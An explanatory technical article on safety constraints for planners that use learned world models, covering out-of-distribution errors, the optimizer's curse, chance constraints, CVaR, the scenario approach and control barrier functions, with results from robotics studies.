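# Safety constraints for planning with learned world models that become unreliable away from their training data

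## Why does a learned world model mislead a planner away from its data?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. Robots, automated vehicles and game-playing programs use such models to compare possible actions before taking any of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds. In an artificial agent, a procedure called a planner uses the world model to search for actions. This spares the agent much risky trial and error, but a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look harmless.

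The model learns from records of past situations and actions, which, together with their frequencies, make up its training distribution. Situations and actions that are rare or missing in the records are out-of-distribution, and the model has to extrapolate to them. The *Roadmap* points out that the most important events may never occur in a fixed training set, so accidents tend to be out-of-distribution.

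A safety limit is a condition that the real system must meet, such as keeping a minimum gap between a vehicle and a wall. Engineers often state such limits as probabilities. A violation occurs when the real system breaks the limit, so a plan can cause one even if the model predicts no collisions.

### One planning step

Most planners of this kind use model predictive control (MPC), a cycle of planning, acting briefly and planning again. In *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an encoder compresses the agent's history $h_t$ of observations and past actions at time $t$ into an internal state, $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$. For any action $a_t$, the model returns a probability distribution over the next internal state $z_{t+1}$, the reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$. The planner feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action of the candidate plan, and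 repeats this to the end of its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. It scores each candidate's whole imagined trajectory, executes the first action or first few actions of the best plan, takes a new observation and starts over.

The planner usually searches by guided sampling. In the cross-entropy method (CEM), a common choice, it draws a few hundred random action sequences, keeps the few dozen that score best, fits a distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution. It repeats this for tens of rounds. With 300 sequences per round and 30 rounds, the planner uses the model to evaluate 9,000 plans before the agent moves.

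Errors can enter at each stage, including the first, where an encoder turns observations into an internal state. Wang and colleagues note that an internal state sufficient for predicting reward may omit a variable on which safety depends. For example, an encoder trained on dry floors may not learn to represent the shine of a wet floor.

Replanning corrects some errors, because each new observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found that success on simulated robot-arm tasks with distant goals rose from 23% of episodes without feedback to 30% with it. Replanning also comes too late if a vehicle has already passed the last point at which it could stop.

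### Two kinds of uncertainty in a braking distance

In an example with invented numbers, a vehicle drives towards a wall and must stop before touching it. On familiar floors, the model has learned a normal distribution of stopping distances with a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The vehicle then drives onto an unfamiliar floor, where the true mean is 9 m and the true standard deviation is 1 m. The model has no braking records from this floor and still predicts 8 m and 0.5 m.

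The half-metre of scatter on familiar floors is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the environment itself. With more records, we could measure this scatter more precisely but not reduce it. The missing metre on the unfamiliar floor reflects epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Twenty-five test stops there would be enough to estimate the true mean with a standard error of 0.2 m, but the 1 m of scatter would remain.

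Suppose the vehicle brakes 10 m from the wall. In the model's prediction, 10 m is four standard deviations above the mean stopping distance, so the probability of a collision is about 1 in 32,000. On the real floor, 10 m is one standard deviation above the mean, and the probability is about 1 in 6. The planner can't detect this difference from the predicted distribution, because its spread covers only how stopping distances vary on floors in the data and doesn't account for the possibility that this floor is a different kind.

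*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap in a very simple case. An agent chooses between two options, each of which pays out with a fixed probability, but its data come only from the first. Any payout probability for the second option fits the data equally well. The researchers trained several models on these data. The models nearly agreed on the first option, and their disagreement on the second was about ten times as large. Such disagreement is one way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, though whether a planner can rely on it to recognise unfamiliar inputs is a separate question.

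### How small errors compound

A model that predicts one step well may predict twenty steps badly. *SkyJEPA* (2026) explains the cause for models of quadrotors. After the first step, the model starts from its own slightly wrong prediction instead of a real state, makes a new error, and carries both errors into the next step.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the result. Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step error, in any state and for any action, measured as the average distance by which one would have to shift the predicted distribution to match the true one. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. (Both the model and the environment have such a factor, and the smaller one counts.) Each step stretches the error so far by at most $K$ and adds at most $\Delta$ of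 its own, so after $n$ steps

$$\text{error}(n) \;\le\; \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

With a one-step error of 1 cm and 20 steps, the bound is about 9 cm for $K = 0.9$, 20 cm for $K = 1$ and 57 cm for $K = 1.1$. The bound therefore depends heavily on the system being controlled. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) likewise found, on simulated and real data, that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of long-range errors more than any other factor.

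The bound holds for any search because $\Delta$ covers every state and every action. But such a $\Delta$ is hard to obtain. Tests on held-out data measure the model's error only where there are data, so they don't measure it on the unfamiliar floor, and the bound can't be calculated without that error.

Many planners use short horizons to limit how much prediction error accumulates, but a short horizon can lead to bad plans even when the model is perfect. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and let the planner look five steps ahead. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away, because a good plan and a poor one can look alike before either gets near the target. Long predictions can also be useful. A model trained on five-step predictions still ranked an expert's actions reliably in predictions thirty steps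 long, and Ni and colleagues trained agents on imagined trajectories of 64 to 512 steps, cutting each one off where their models disagreed too much. These results suggest that where the errors occur matters at least as much as how many steps they have to grow.

### Why search finds the errors

A model's risk estimate for a fixed plan may be too high or too low, and over many such estimates the errors might roughly balance. But a planner compares estimates for thousands of plans and keeps the plan with the lowest estimated risk. That estimate can be low because the plan is safe or because the model underestimates its risk.

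Even with a flawless model, a planner can favor plans whose risk it has underestimated if it estimates risk from a limited number of runs. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans each have a true violation risk of 5%, and the planner tests each one in 100 simulated runs. A given plan has probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.0059$ of passing every run, so about six of the 1,000 will show no failures. The planner will prefer these six and estimate their risk at zero, even though they are no safer than the others.

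Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size for planners that rank plans by predicted cost. If $N$ plans are about equally good in reality and the model's errors on them are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. That is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 plans and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. The derivation assumes a fixed list of candidates, but CEM generates each batch from the best plans in the previous one. For real planners, the paper therefore treats the formula as a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

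A little more simulation corrects this kind of sampling luck, since each of the six plans will fail about five times if it is run 100 more times. It doesn't correct systematic model error. Suppose the model is wrong about ten of the 1,000 plans. Their true risk is 5%, like that of the rest, but in simulation they fail on average only once in 1,000 runs. After 100 runs per plan, about nine of these ten have a clean record, along with about six of the others. After 1,000 runs per plan, about four of the ten are still clean and none of the others are. The extra runs have removed the lucky plans, so the planner's shortlist now contains only plans that the model misjudges. Likewise, a million stops simulated with the braking model would produce about 32 collisions, matching its figure of 1 in 32,000, but about one in six real stops on the unfamiliar floor would hit the wall.

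Jia and colleagues add that an error common to all candidate plans does not change which plan is best. But a safety limit is fixed, so the same error can make an unsafe plan appear to satisfy it. If the model underestimates every stopping distance by a metre, the ranking of the plans stays the same, but the vehicle can still hit a wall.

### What planners do with real models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tracked this process in publicly released world models that predict in the feature space of an image encoder. After every round of the planner's search, they executed its current plan in the simulator. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success with CEM peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. Tripling the number of candidates brought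 no significant gain.

In the same study, when two candidate plans differed in predicted cost, an average of 85% of that difference carried over to the real outcomes at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then the planner was selecting mostly on model error. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar effect for a planner that follows gradients instead of sampling. Over as many as 90 optimisation steps, the extra search improved the model's score much more than the executed outcome. Gradient-based planners may not be worse than sampling in this respect, however. In a safety benchmark, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner was too optimistic by nearly the same amount, with no evidence that its gradient-based hybrid exploited the model more than sampling did.

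The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Jia and colleagues also found both patterns. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner's cost was a sound measure when they computed it on real outcomes: a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time. When they computed it on the model's predictions, that fell to 54%, close to chance. On PushT, a simpler task of pushing a block across a plane, most failures happened because the search missed a good plan. In 29 of 34 failures with one model, a known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried. When the researchers degraded that model by storing its parameters at lower precision,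 most PushT failures also came from misjudged plans.

All of these studies except the safety benchmark count goals reached, which is a lenient test because a planner can often try again after missing a goal, but not after a collision. On Wall, a second plan raised CEM's success to 0.88, with each search stopped after ten rounds.

### Where the models go wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, give the broadest recent evidence on where the errors arise. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated control tasks and held out ten more. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and they find three sources of it. First, the encoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given a maze that was not in its data, the model reconstructed the agent and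 the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze. Second, the predictor can ignore the action, so that every plan appears to lead to much the same future. Third, a long prediction can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. The encoder error is perhaps the worst for safety, because the planner then evaluates every plan against the wrong layout.

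Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the data. On the ten unseen tasks, the model's predicted video was much less accurate than a freeze-frame of the last real image. After further training that included 50 recorded episodes per new task, it was more accurate than the freeze-frame. Sampling the existing data evenly across tasks, so that short tasks counted as much as long ones, also reduced the errors modestly. Because these experiments changed the data, they support the causal claim better than a correlation between thin data and large errors would. They used only simulated tasks and one fairly small model, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.

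*stable-worldmodel* (2026) also reports that planning success dropped sharply under even mild changes to the scene for most of the models it tested. Prediction error grew as the tests moved away from the training data, but successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors. Average error can therefore be a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed, apparently because a small error that affects the planner's choice can do more harm than a large one that doesn't.

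A plan can be unlike the training data even when each of its actions is similar to actions in that data. *Back on Track* (2026) draws candidates from around the actions of an existing controller, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. When Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range in the training data, the share of solved problems that CEM went on to lose fell from 52% to 37% on Wall. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, it stayed at 16%. Each action in those plans was within the training range, but the model mispredicted the sequence.

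Mislabelled data can also mislead a planner. Wall had one of the highest failure rates in their study because of a labelling fault. In the released data, each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and passed its validation test, but it predicted half the true change in position, and overlarge actions scored well in planning. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82. More data labelled the same way would not have fixed the fault, and measuring coverage alone would not have revealed it.

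## How does a chance constraint limit the risk of a plan?

A planner that only looks for the best score has no ceiling on the risk it accepts. A chance constraint supplies one, by requiring the probability of a violation to stay at or below a chosen risk level. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in operations research in 1959, for problems in which a firm has to commit to a plan before it knows quantities such as demand. In today's notation, the constraint is

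$$P\big(g(x,\xi)\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the plan, $\xi$ is everything random about the outcome, $g$ measures how far the outcome goes past the safety limit, so a positive value means a violation, and $\varepsilon$ is the risk level. For the vehicle approaching the wall, $x$ is the distance from the wall at which it brakes, $\xi$ is its stopping distance, and $g = \xi - x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability that it hits the wall must be at most 1%. Among the plans that meet the constraint, the planner picks the one that does best on its objective, such as finishing fastest.

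A risk level of zero is often impossible to meet. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so under the braking model every distance leaves some probability of a collision.

### Why not limit the expected cost?

A limit on an average can allow a lot of risk. If the average stopping distance only had to be no greater than the distance to the wall, the vehicle could brake 8 m from the wall and crash half the time.

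Designers more often limit the expected number of steps that violate the safety constraint. This comes closer to a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violating steps. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the risk at or below 1%. Looser limits control the risk much less tightly. An expected number of 0.5 could mean that half of all runs contain one violating step, or that one run in 200 contains a hundred. Many planners also discount future violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for only 0.37 of a collision now.

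Another common approach subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward. The designer can't read the resulting risk off the size of the penalty, so has to try several sizes and measure. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues) compared penalties with a chance constraint on a task where an agent must work out its own position and stop at a goal worth 100 points. It varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000 points to find the available trade-offs between reward and failure. A planner with a chance constraint that limited the probability of failure to 1% did better than all of these trade-offs, and about 1% of its runs failed.

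### From single steps to a whole run

Limiting the probability of a safety violation to 1% at each step can still leave a high probability of a violation during a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of a violation, independent of the others, a run of 100 steps has at least one violation with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability that at least one step in the run has a violation.

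If failures at different steps are not independent, the risk per step does not determine the risk of the whole run, even when we know the number of steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole floor is icy, in which case the vehicle fails at every step. Each step has a 1% risk, and so does the run. Now suppose instead that a box stands at one of 100 places on the route, each equally likely. Each step again has a 1% risk, but the vehicle is certain to hit the box during the run.

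By the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities, whatever the dependence between them. Лimiting each step's risk to $\varepsilon/N$ therefore keeps the total risk of an $N$-step run to at most $\varepsilon$. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument for a controller with known dynamics. They prove that if the controller meets a certain safety condition at each step with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/N$, the system stays within its limits for all $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

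Equal shares are the simplest choice, but any shares that add up to $\varepsilon$ work. Choosing the shares is called risk allocation. A planner can give most of the allowance to the few steps where a little risk saves a lot of time, and almost none to steps that are safe anyway.

The union bound never understates the risk of a run, but it can greatly overstate it. On the possibly icy floor, it gives 100% when the true risk is 1%. Some planners instead multiply the steps' survival probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. For the certain collision with the box, this gives a risk of only 63%. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole runs and counts each run with one or more collisions as a single failure. This accounts for the dependence between steps without requiring any assumption about it.

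### A margin in metres

The constraint has an exact solution when the uncertain quantity is normal. If stopping distance has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the vehicle must brake at

$$x \;\ge\; \mu + z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For a 1% risk, $z = 2.33$, and the braking model gives $8 + 2.33 \times 0.5 = 9.16$ m.

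This is a case of constraint tightening, in which the planner enforces a stricter limit than the real one. It can treat the predicted 8 m as exact if it also treats the wall as 1.16 m closer than it is. The same formula works for any linear limit $a^\top s \le b$ on a state $s$ with predicted mean $\bar s$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The planner enforces $a^\top \bar s + z_{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a} \le b$, which takes hardly more computation than the original limit.

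The braking distance also depends on how the total risk is divided among stops. Suppose the vehicle makes 100 stops and the total risk must stay at 1%. Equal shares allow 0.01% per stop, so $z$ rises to 3.72 and the braking distance to 9.86 m. If only ten of the stops face a wall and the others have open floor ahead, those ten can have 0.1% each, and 9.55 m is enough.

Cutting the permitted risk a hundredfold requires only an extra 0.70 m here because a normal distribution has thin tails. Real stopping distances may have fatter tails, and a few hundred recorded stops contain almost no information about the worst one in 10,000.

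### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint counts violations without regard to their size. A vehicle that touches the wall at walking pace and one that hits it at full speed each count as one collision. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for size by averaging the worst outcomes, which at the 1% level means the worst 1%. In the braking model, these are the stopping distances above 9.16 m, and their average is 9.33 m. A planner that requires this average to fall short of the wall therefore starts braking 9.33 m from the wall.

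CVaR is a safe substitute for the chance constraint because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it. If the worst 1% of outcomes are within the limit on average, then the mildest of them is within the limit too, and at most 1% of all outcomes can exceed it. At 9.33 m, the model's collision probability is only 0.4%. CVaR also rejects some plans that the chance constraint would allow, because the mildest of the worst 1% can be within the limit when their average isn't.

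The other attraction is convexity. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted, and a search that finds a local optimum has found a global one. Chance constraints can break convexity even in simple cases. Suppose at most one of two obstacles appears in a robot's corridor, each with probability 1%. One leaves only the left edge free, and the other leaves only the right edge free. Standing at either edge carries a 1% risk of collision, while standing in the middle carries a 2% risk. A 1% limit therefore permits both edges but not the point halfway between them.

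R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g) \;=\; \min_t \Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g - t,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

If $g$ is convex in the plan for every possible outcome, the expression in braces is jointly convex in the plan and $t$, so minimising over $t$ leaves a convex function of the plan. The constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g) \le 0$ therefore gives a convex set of plans. In the corridor, this set is empty, because collisions make up the worst 1% of outcomes at both edges and in the middle.

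A neural world model's predictions are rarely convex in the actions. CVaR is still a safe substitute for the chance constraint, but the optimiser can still get stuck in a poor local optimum. CVaR also loses some of its benefit if the planner records only whether a run failed, and not by how much. Brudermüller and colleagues show that it then reduces to a stricter chance constraint. In their comparison, the CVaR setting was equivalent to lowering a 20% risk level to 12%, and the robot completed fewer runs as the number of samples grew.

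### Planning against sampled outcomes

A world model often provides only samples from its predicted distribution, not a formula for it. The scenario approach draws $N$ samples and searches for the best plan that causes no violation in any of them. In the vehicle example, the planner draws $N$ stopping distances from the model and brakes when the remaining distance equals the longest one.

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 how far such a plan can be trusted. Let $V$ be the violation probability of the chosen plan, under the distribution that produced the samples. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables,

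$$P(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The left side is the probability of drawing a set of samples that produces a plan riskier than $\varepsilon$. One minus this probability is the confidence.

With a single decision variable, the sum reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as the braking example shows. The vehicle has more than a 1% risk only if it brakes closer than 9.16 m, which requires all $N$ sampled stopping distances to be shorter than that. Each is shorter with probability 0.99, so all of them are with probability $0.99^N$. A confidence of $1 - 10^{-6}$ requires $0.99^N \le 10^{-6}$, so $N$ must be at least 1,375.

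In this formula, raising the confidence adds far fewer samples than lowering the risk level. A confidence of 95% would take 299 samples, and reducing the chance of an unlucky draw from one in 20 to one in a million multiplies that number by less than five. Lowering the risk level from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the original figure by ten, to about 13,800. Using ten decision variables instead of one raises the original figure to about 3,300.

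The bound applies to the plan that the optimiser selected using these samples, so it already accounts for the fact that a search tends to pick plans that meet the constraint on the samples by luck. It holds because at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution to a convex problem, and the others act as a test of that solution. The argument fails for most neural world models, where the problem isn't convex.

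The approach is also cautious. The longest of 1,375 sampled stopping distances is typically about 9.64 m. At that distance, the model's collision probability is 0.05%, while the constraint allows 1%.

### Allowing a few failures among the samples

A robot that replans several times a second may not have time for thousands of simulated runs per plan. The method of Brudermüller and colleagues works with about 100, and accepts plans that fail in a few of them. With a 5% risk level, the obvious rule would permit five failures in 100. But a plan with a true risk of just over 5% would pass that test 62% of the time. They therefore choose the largest number of failures $k$ for which such a plan passes with probability at most $\beta$:

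$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{N-j}\;\le\;\beta.$$

For $\beta = 5\%$, this permits one failure in 100 samples, or 38 in 1,000.

The calculation is valid for a plan that is fixed before the samples are drawn. A planner uses the samples to search for its plan, so the optimizer's curse applies. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their planner as a heuristic unless it tests the final plan on fresh samples. Even then, if a planner keeps proposing new plans until one passes, each attempt is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass.

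In their experiments, the problem was small. A simulated robot had to pass one obstacle whose position followed a normal distribution. For each setting, they planned 100,000 times and tested every plan on 10,000 new obstacle positions. At the 5% risk level with 100 samples, the plans had an average collision probability of 2.2%, and 5.0% of them exceeded the limit, as intended. With 1,000 samples, the figures were 3.9% and 5.4%. Across all risk levels from 5% to 80%, between 3% and 8% of plans exceeded their limit, possibly because the planner adjusts only a few points along the path and so has little room to exploit lucky samples.

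A bound that covers every possible plan at once would remove the doubt. Such a bound exists for round robots and obstacles, but it is too loose to use at risk levels of 20% or less, even with 1,000 samples.

Plans with a lower risk limit generally take longer to carry out. When the obstacle could be in any of three areas, lowering the risk level from 20% to 5% made the average motion take about 70% longer.

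They also ran the planner inside an MPC loop with four or five randomly moving obstacles. It used 100 samples per plan and replanned every quarter of a second. At a 5% risk level, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs in each of three environments. A planner that avoided only the obstacles' average predicted paths crashed in half of its runs in the hardest environment.

The collision rate fell so far below the permitted 5% because the robot replanned often. Each plan covered five seconds, but the robot executed only the first quarter-second before correcting its course, and most of the predicted collisions lay further ahead. Replanning would not help a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. In MPC, the constraint also applies to each plan separately, and every new plan comes with a new 5% allowance, so the risk over a long run could in principle add up to far more than 5%.

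In one test, a real robot arm had to cross a conveyor belt while a box moved along it and reversed direction at random. Collisions were rare in the 70 runs at each setting, even at high risk levels. But the planner had access to the rule that governed the box's reversals, because the researchers had programmed that rule.

### Tree search when the state is hidden

Agents often can't observe their situation directly and have to plan from a belief, a probability distribution over the states they might be in. Moss and colleagues built ConstrainedZero for this setting. It trains a neural network to estimate from a belief which actions look promising, how much reward will follow, and the probability that the run will fail. The network learns to estimate failure from beliefs in simulated runs, each labelled by whether a failure occurred later in the run.

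To choose an action, the agent searches a tree of possible futures. At each branch, it combines the probability $p$ of failing now with the network's estimate $p'$ of failing later, as $p + (1-p)\,p'$. (An optional discount on $p'$ makes the estimate smaller than the risk of the full run.) The agent averages these values over repeated visits and chooses the most rewarding action whose estimated risk is below a threshold.

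The threshold starts at the target risk level and never falls below it. During the search, a rule borrowed from conformal prediction raises the threshold when recently explored actions look riskier than its current value, and lowers it when they look safer. As a result, at least one action always remains available.

Moss and colleagues tested the agent on 100 simulated runs per task, with and without this adjustment. In the table, "localisation" is the task of finding a goal and stopping at it. A failure in aircraft avoidance means passing within 50 m of another aircraft's altitude, and a failure in carbon storage means any leak of the injected gas.

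| Task | Target risk | Failures with adjustable threshold | Failures with fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Surprisingly, the stricter rule failed much more often, probably because the search gives every action above the threshold a score of zero. When no action qualifies, the search cannot favour the least dangerous one. A planner with a hard limit needs a sensible fallback for when no action satisfies it.

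The adjustable threshold limits risk less strictly than a chance constraint, since the agent can take an action whose estimated risk is above 1%. Moss and colleagues note that the result may deviate from the target. A hundred runs are also too few to confirm a 1% risk, because even zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

Relying on a learned risk estimate alone can be unsafe. In one of their comparisons, an agent that looked one step ahead and chose its actions using only the network's failure estimate failed in 80% of the localisation runs, though in none of the runs on the other two tasks.

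### Checking plans in a learned latent model

ConstrainedZero searches with the simulator's dynamics, whereas *LaPlaSS* (Reeves and Williams, 2024) plans for systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn from recorded trajectories. It trains a network that compresses states and controls into an internal (latent) space and can generate random predictions of the next state. It also fits a simple linear model in that space, which makes plans quick to compute.

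The method plans with the linear model and checks each plan with the more accurate network. The check simulates the plan about 10,000 times, fits a normal distribution to the predicted positions at each step, and calculates the probability of touching each obstacle. To get the total risk, it multiplies the survival probabilities of the steps, which assumes that the steps are independent. If the total risk is too high, the method adds a constraint that keeps the path further from the obstacle at the riskiest point, then plans again. This repeats until a plan passes or no solution remains.

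In 100 trials with a 10% risk limit, this procedure found plans with an average estimated risk of 3.2% in about 11 seconds. An earlier method took more than 120 seconds, but its plans had a risk of 2.3% and a cost (the quantity the planner minimizes) about 13% lower. These trials used known equations of motion instead of the learned network, so they test the planning procedure but not the model. Reeves and Williams trained the learned version on more than ten hours of quadrotor flights and showed one planned path around an obstacle. They report no flight along that path, so the collision risk of such plans in real flight is still unmeasured.

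### The probability is the model's

Every probability so far comes from a model of what will happen. On the familiar floors, the braking model is right, and the vehicle hits the wall in 1% of stops from 9.16 m. On the unfamiliar floor, 9.16 m is only 0.16 standard deviations above the true mean stopping distance of 9 m, so the vehicle hits the wall in 44% of stops, but the planner still calculates a risk of 1%.

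| Rule | Braking distance | Risk in the model | Risk on the unfamiliar floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stopping distance | 8.00 m | 50% | 84% |
| Gaussian margin, 1% | 9.16 m | 1% | 44% |
| CVaR, 1% | 9.33 m | 0.4% | 37% |
| Scenario approach, 1,375 samples (typical) | 9.64 m | 0.05% | 26% |

The more cautious rules reduce the risk only by braking earlier, and none brings it close to 1%. A true 1% risk on this floor requires 11.33 m. To get that distance from the Gaussian margin, a designer would have to set the allowed risk to about 1 in 70 billion, and could not work out that number from the model.

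More samples from the same model don't correct its errors. In the method of Brudermüller and colleagues, they reduce the safety margin because the planner needs less allowance for sampling error, so the plans' average risk rose from 2.2% to 3.9% with ten times the samples. If the model is wrong, some of the lost margin may have protected the robot by accident. The scenario approach becomes more cautious with more samples, but this may not be enough. If the vehicle starts braking at a distance equal to the longest of a million simulated stops, typically 10.4 m, it would still hit the wall about 8% of the time, even though the certificate puts the risk below 1 in 70,000.

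Brudermüller and colleagues call a representative model of the uncertainty a core assumption, and Reeves and Williams assume that their data adequately cover the conditions in which the system will operate. The experiments don't test what happens when such assumptions fail, because both the simulated robot and the agents of Moss and colleagues faced the same distributions in testing as in planning. A remedy has to change the probabilities, for example by planning against a set of plausible distributions (an ambiguity set) or by setting margins from measured errors, as in conformal prediction.

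Even rare visits to unfamiliar conditions can push the overall risk above the limit. If 2% of the vehicle's stops are on the unfamiliar floor, braking at 9.16 m gives an overall collision risk of 1.9%, nearly twice the limit. That share may rise if the planner chooses the route, because its search favours plans whose risk the model underestimates.

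## Does enforcing a limit inside the model protect the real system?

A planner can obey a safety limit in all of its predictions and still break it in reality. Researchers measure how often this happens by having an agent plan under the limit in its world model and counting violations in the environment. In the studies below, the environment is also a simulator, but the planner knows it only through data. Samuel Younger ran the most direct test in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, where the planner had only a fixed set of recordings.

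### A barrier at every planned step

Younger's planner uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Every step of a plan must satisfy

$$h(z_{k+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,h(z_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the internal state at planned step $k$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a step can use up at most 5% of the remaining margin. Suppose a vehicle is 11 m from a wall and must stay 1 m clear of it, so $h$ is 10 m. It may get at most 0.5 m closer in the next step and 0.475 m closer in the one after, which forces it to slow down as it approaches. After ten steps, it still has about 6 m of margin. As long as the vehicle obeys the rule, $h$ can't become negative, because 95% of a positive number is positive.

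A planner that only required $h \ge 0$ at each planned step could choose a plan that ends at full speed just short of the wall, because the collision would come after its horizon. The barrier rule makes such plans much harder to choose.

In Younger's version, a neural network uses the internal state to estimate the distance to the nearest hazard, and $h$ is this distance minus a safety margin. Another network predicts the next internal state, so the rule holds only in the model. On a slippery floor, the model might predict that braking will limit the next step to 0.475 m when the vehicle will slide 0.6 m.

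A network can learn the distance to a violation only if the observations reveal that distance. Younger's robot has a simulated lidar that measures how close the hazards are. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two ways observations can fall short. With an estimation gap, they don't show whether the system is breaking the limit now, as when a robot that must avoid overheating something has only a colour camera. With a prediction gap, they show a violation once it occurs but give no reliable warning. The braking vehicle on the unfamiliar floor has a prediction gap, because it can see the wall but not how well its tyres will grip.

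### Violations in the environment

Younger used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In both, a small robot drives to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for getting closer and a bonus point for arriving. PointGoal1, the easier task, has eight circular hazards in a 3 by 3 m area. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a 4 by 4 m area, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends at the first violation.

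The recordings contained about 0.9 million steps for the easier task and 1.15 million for the harder one. They included many violations, and only 329 of the 3,442 recorded runs on the harder task finished without one.

Younger compared three ways of searching for a plan under the same barrier rule. Two were sampling planners, CEM and a related method called MPPI, which gives better-scoring sequences more weight. The third, successive convexification, starts from a sampled plan, replaces the learned networks with linear approximations around that plan, and solves the resulting convex problem. It accepts the solution only if it achieves enough of the expected improvement in the full model, and it repeats the process up to 40 times. To match the computing time of successive convexification, the sampling planners drew 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as it used to find its starting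 plan.

Each planner ran 30 episodes per configuration, on the same 30 layouts. The main comparison covers both tasks and four safety margins from 0.1 to 0.5 m, for a total of 240 episodes per planner. Successive convexification had a violation in 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for each sampling planner. This doesn't settle which is safer, because the 95% interval for the difference from MPPI runs from 9.0 percentage points lower to 1.5 higher, and the interval for CEM is similar. When Younger repeated the test on four other trained models, the small advantage disappeared. Across all six models, the average differences were below one percentage point.

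The starting plan mattered much more. When successive convexification started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, 58% of episodes ended in a violation. Sampling more sequences did not visibly improve safety. On the easier task, increasing the number of sequences per round from 512 to 65,536 changed MPPI's violation rate from 23% to 24% and CEM's from 18% to 26%.

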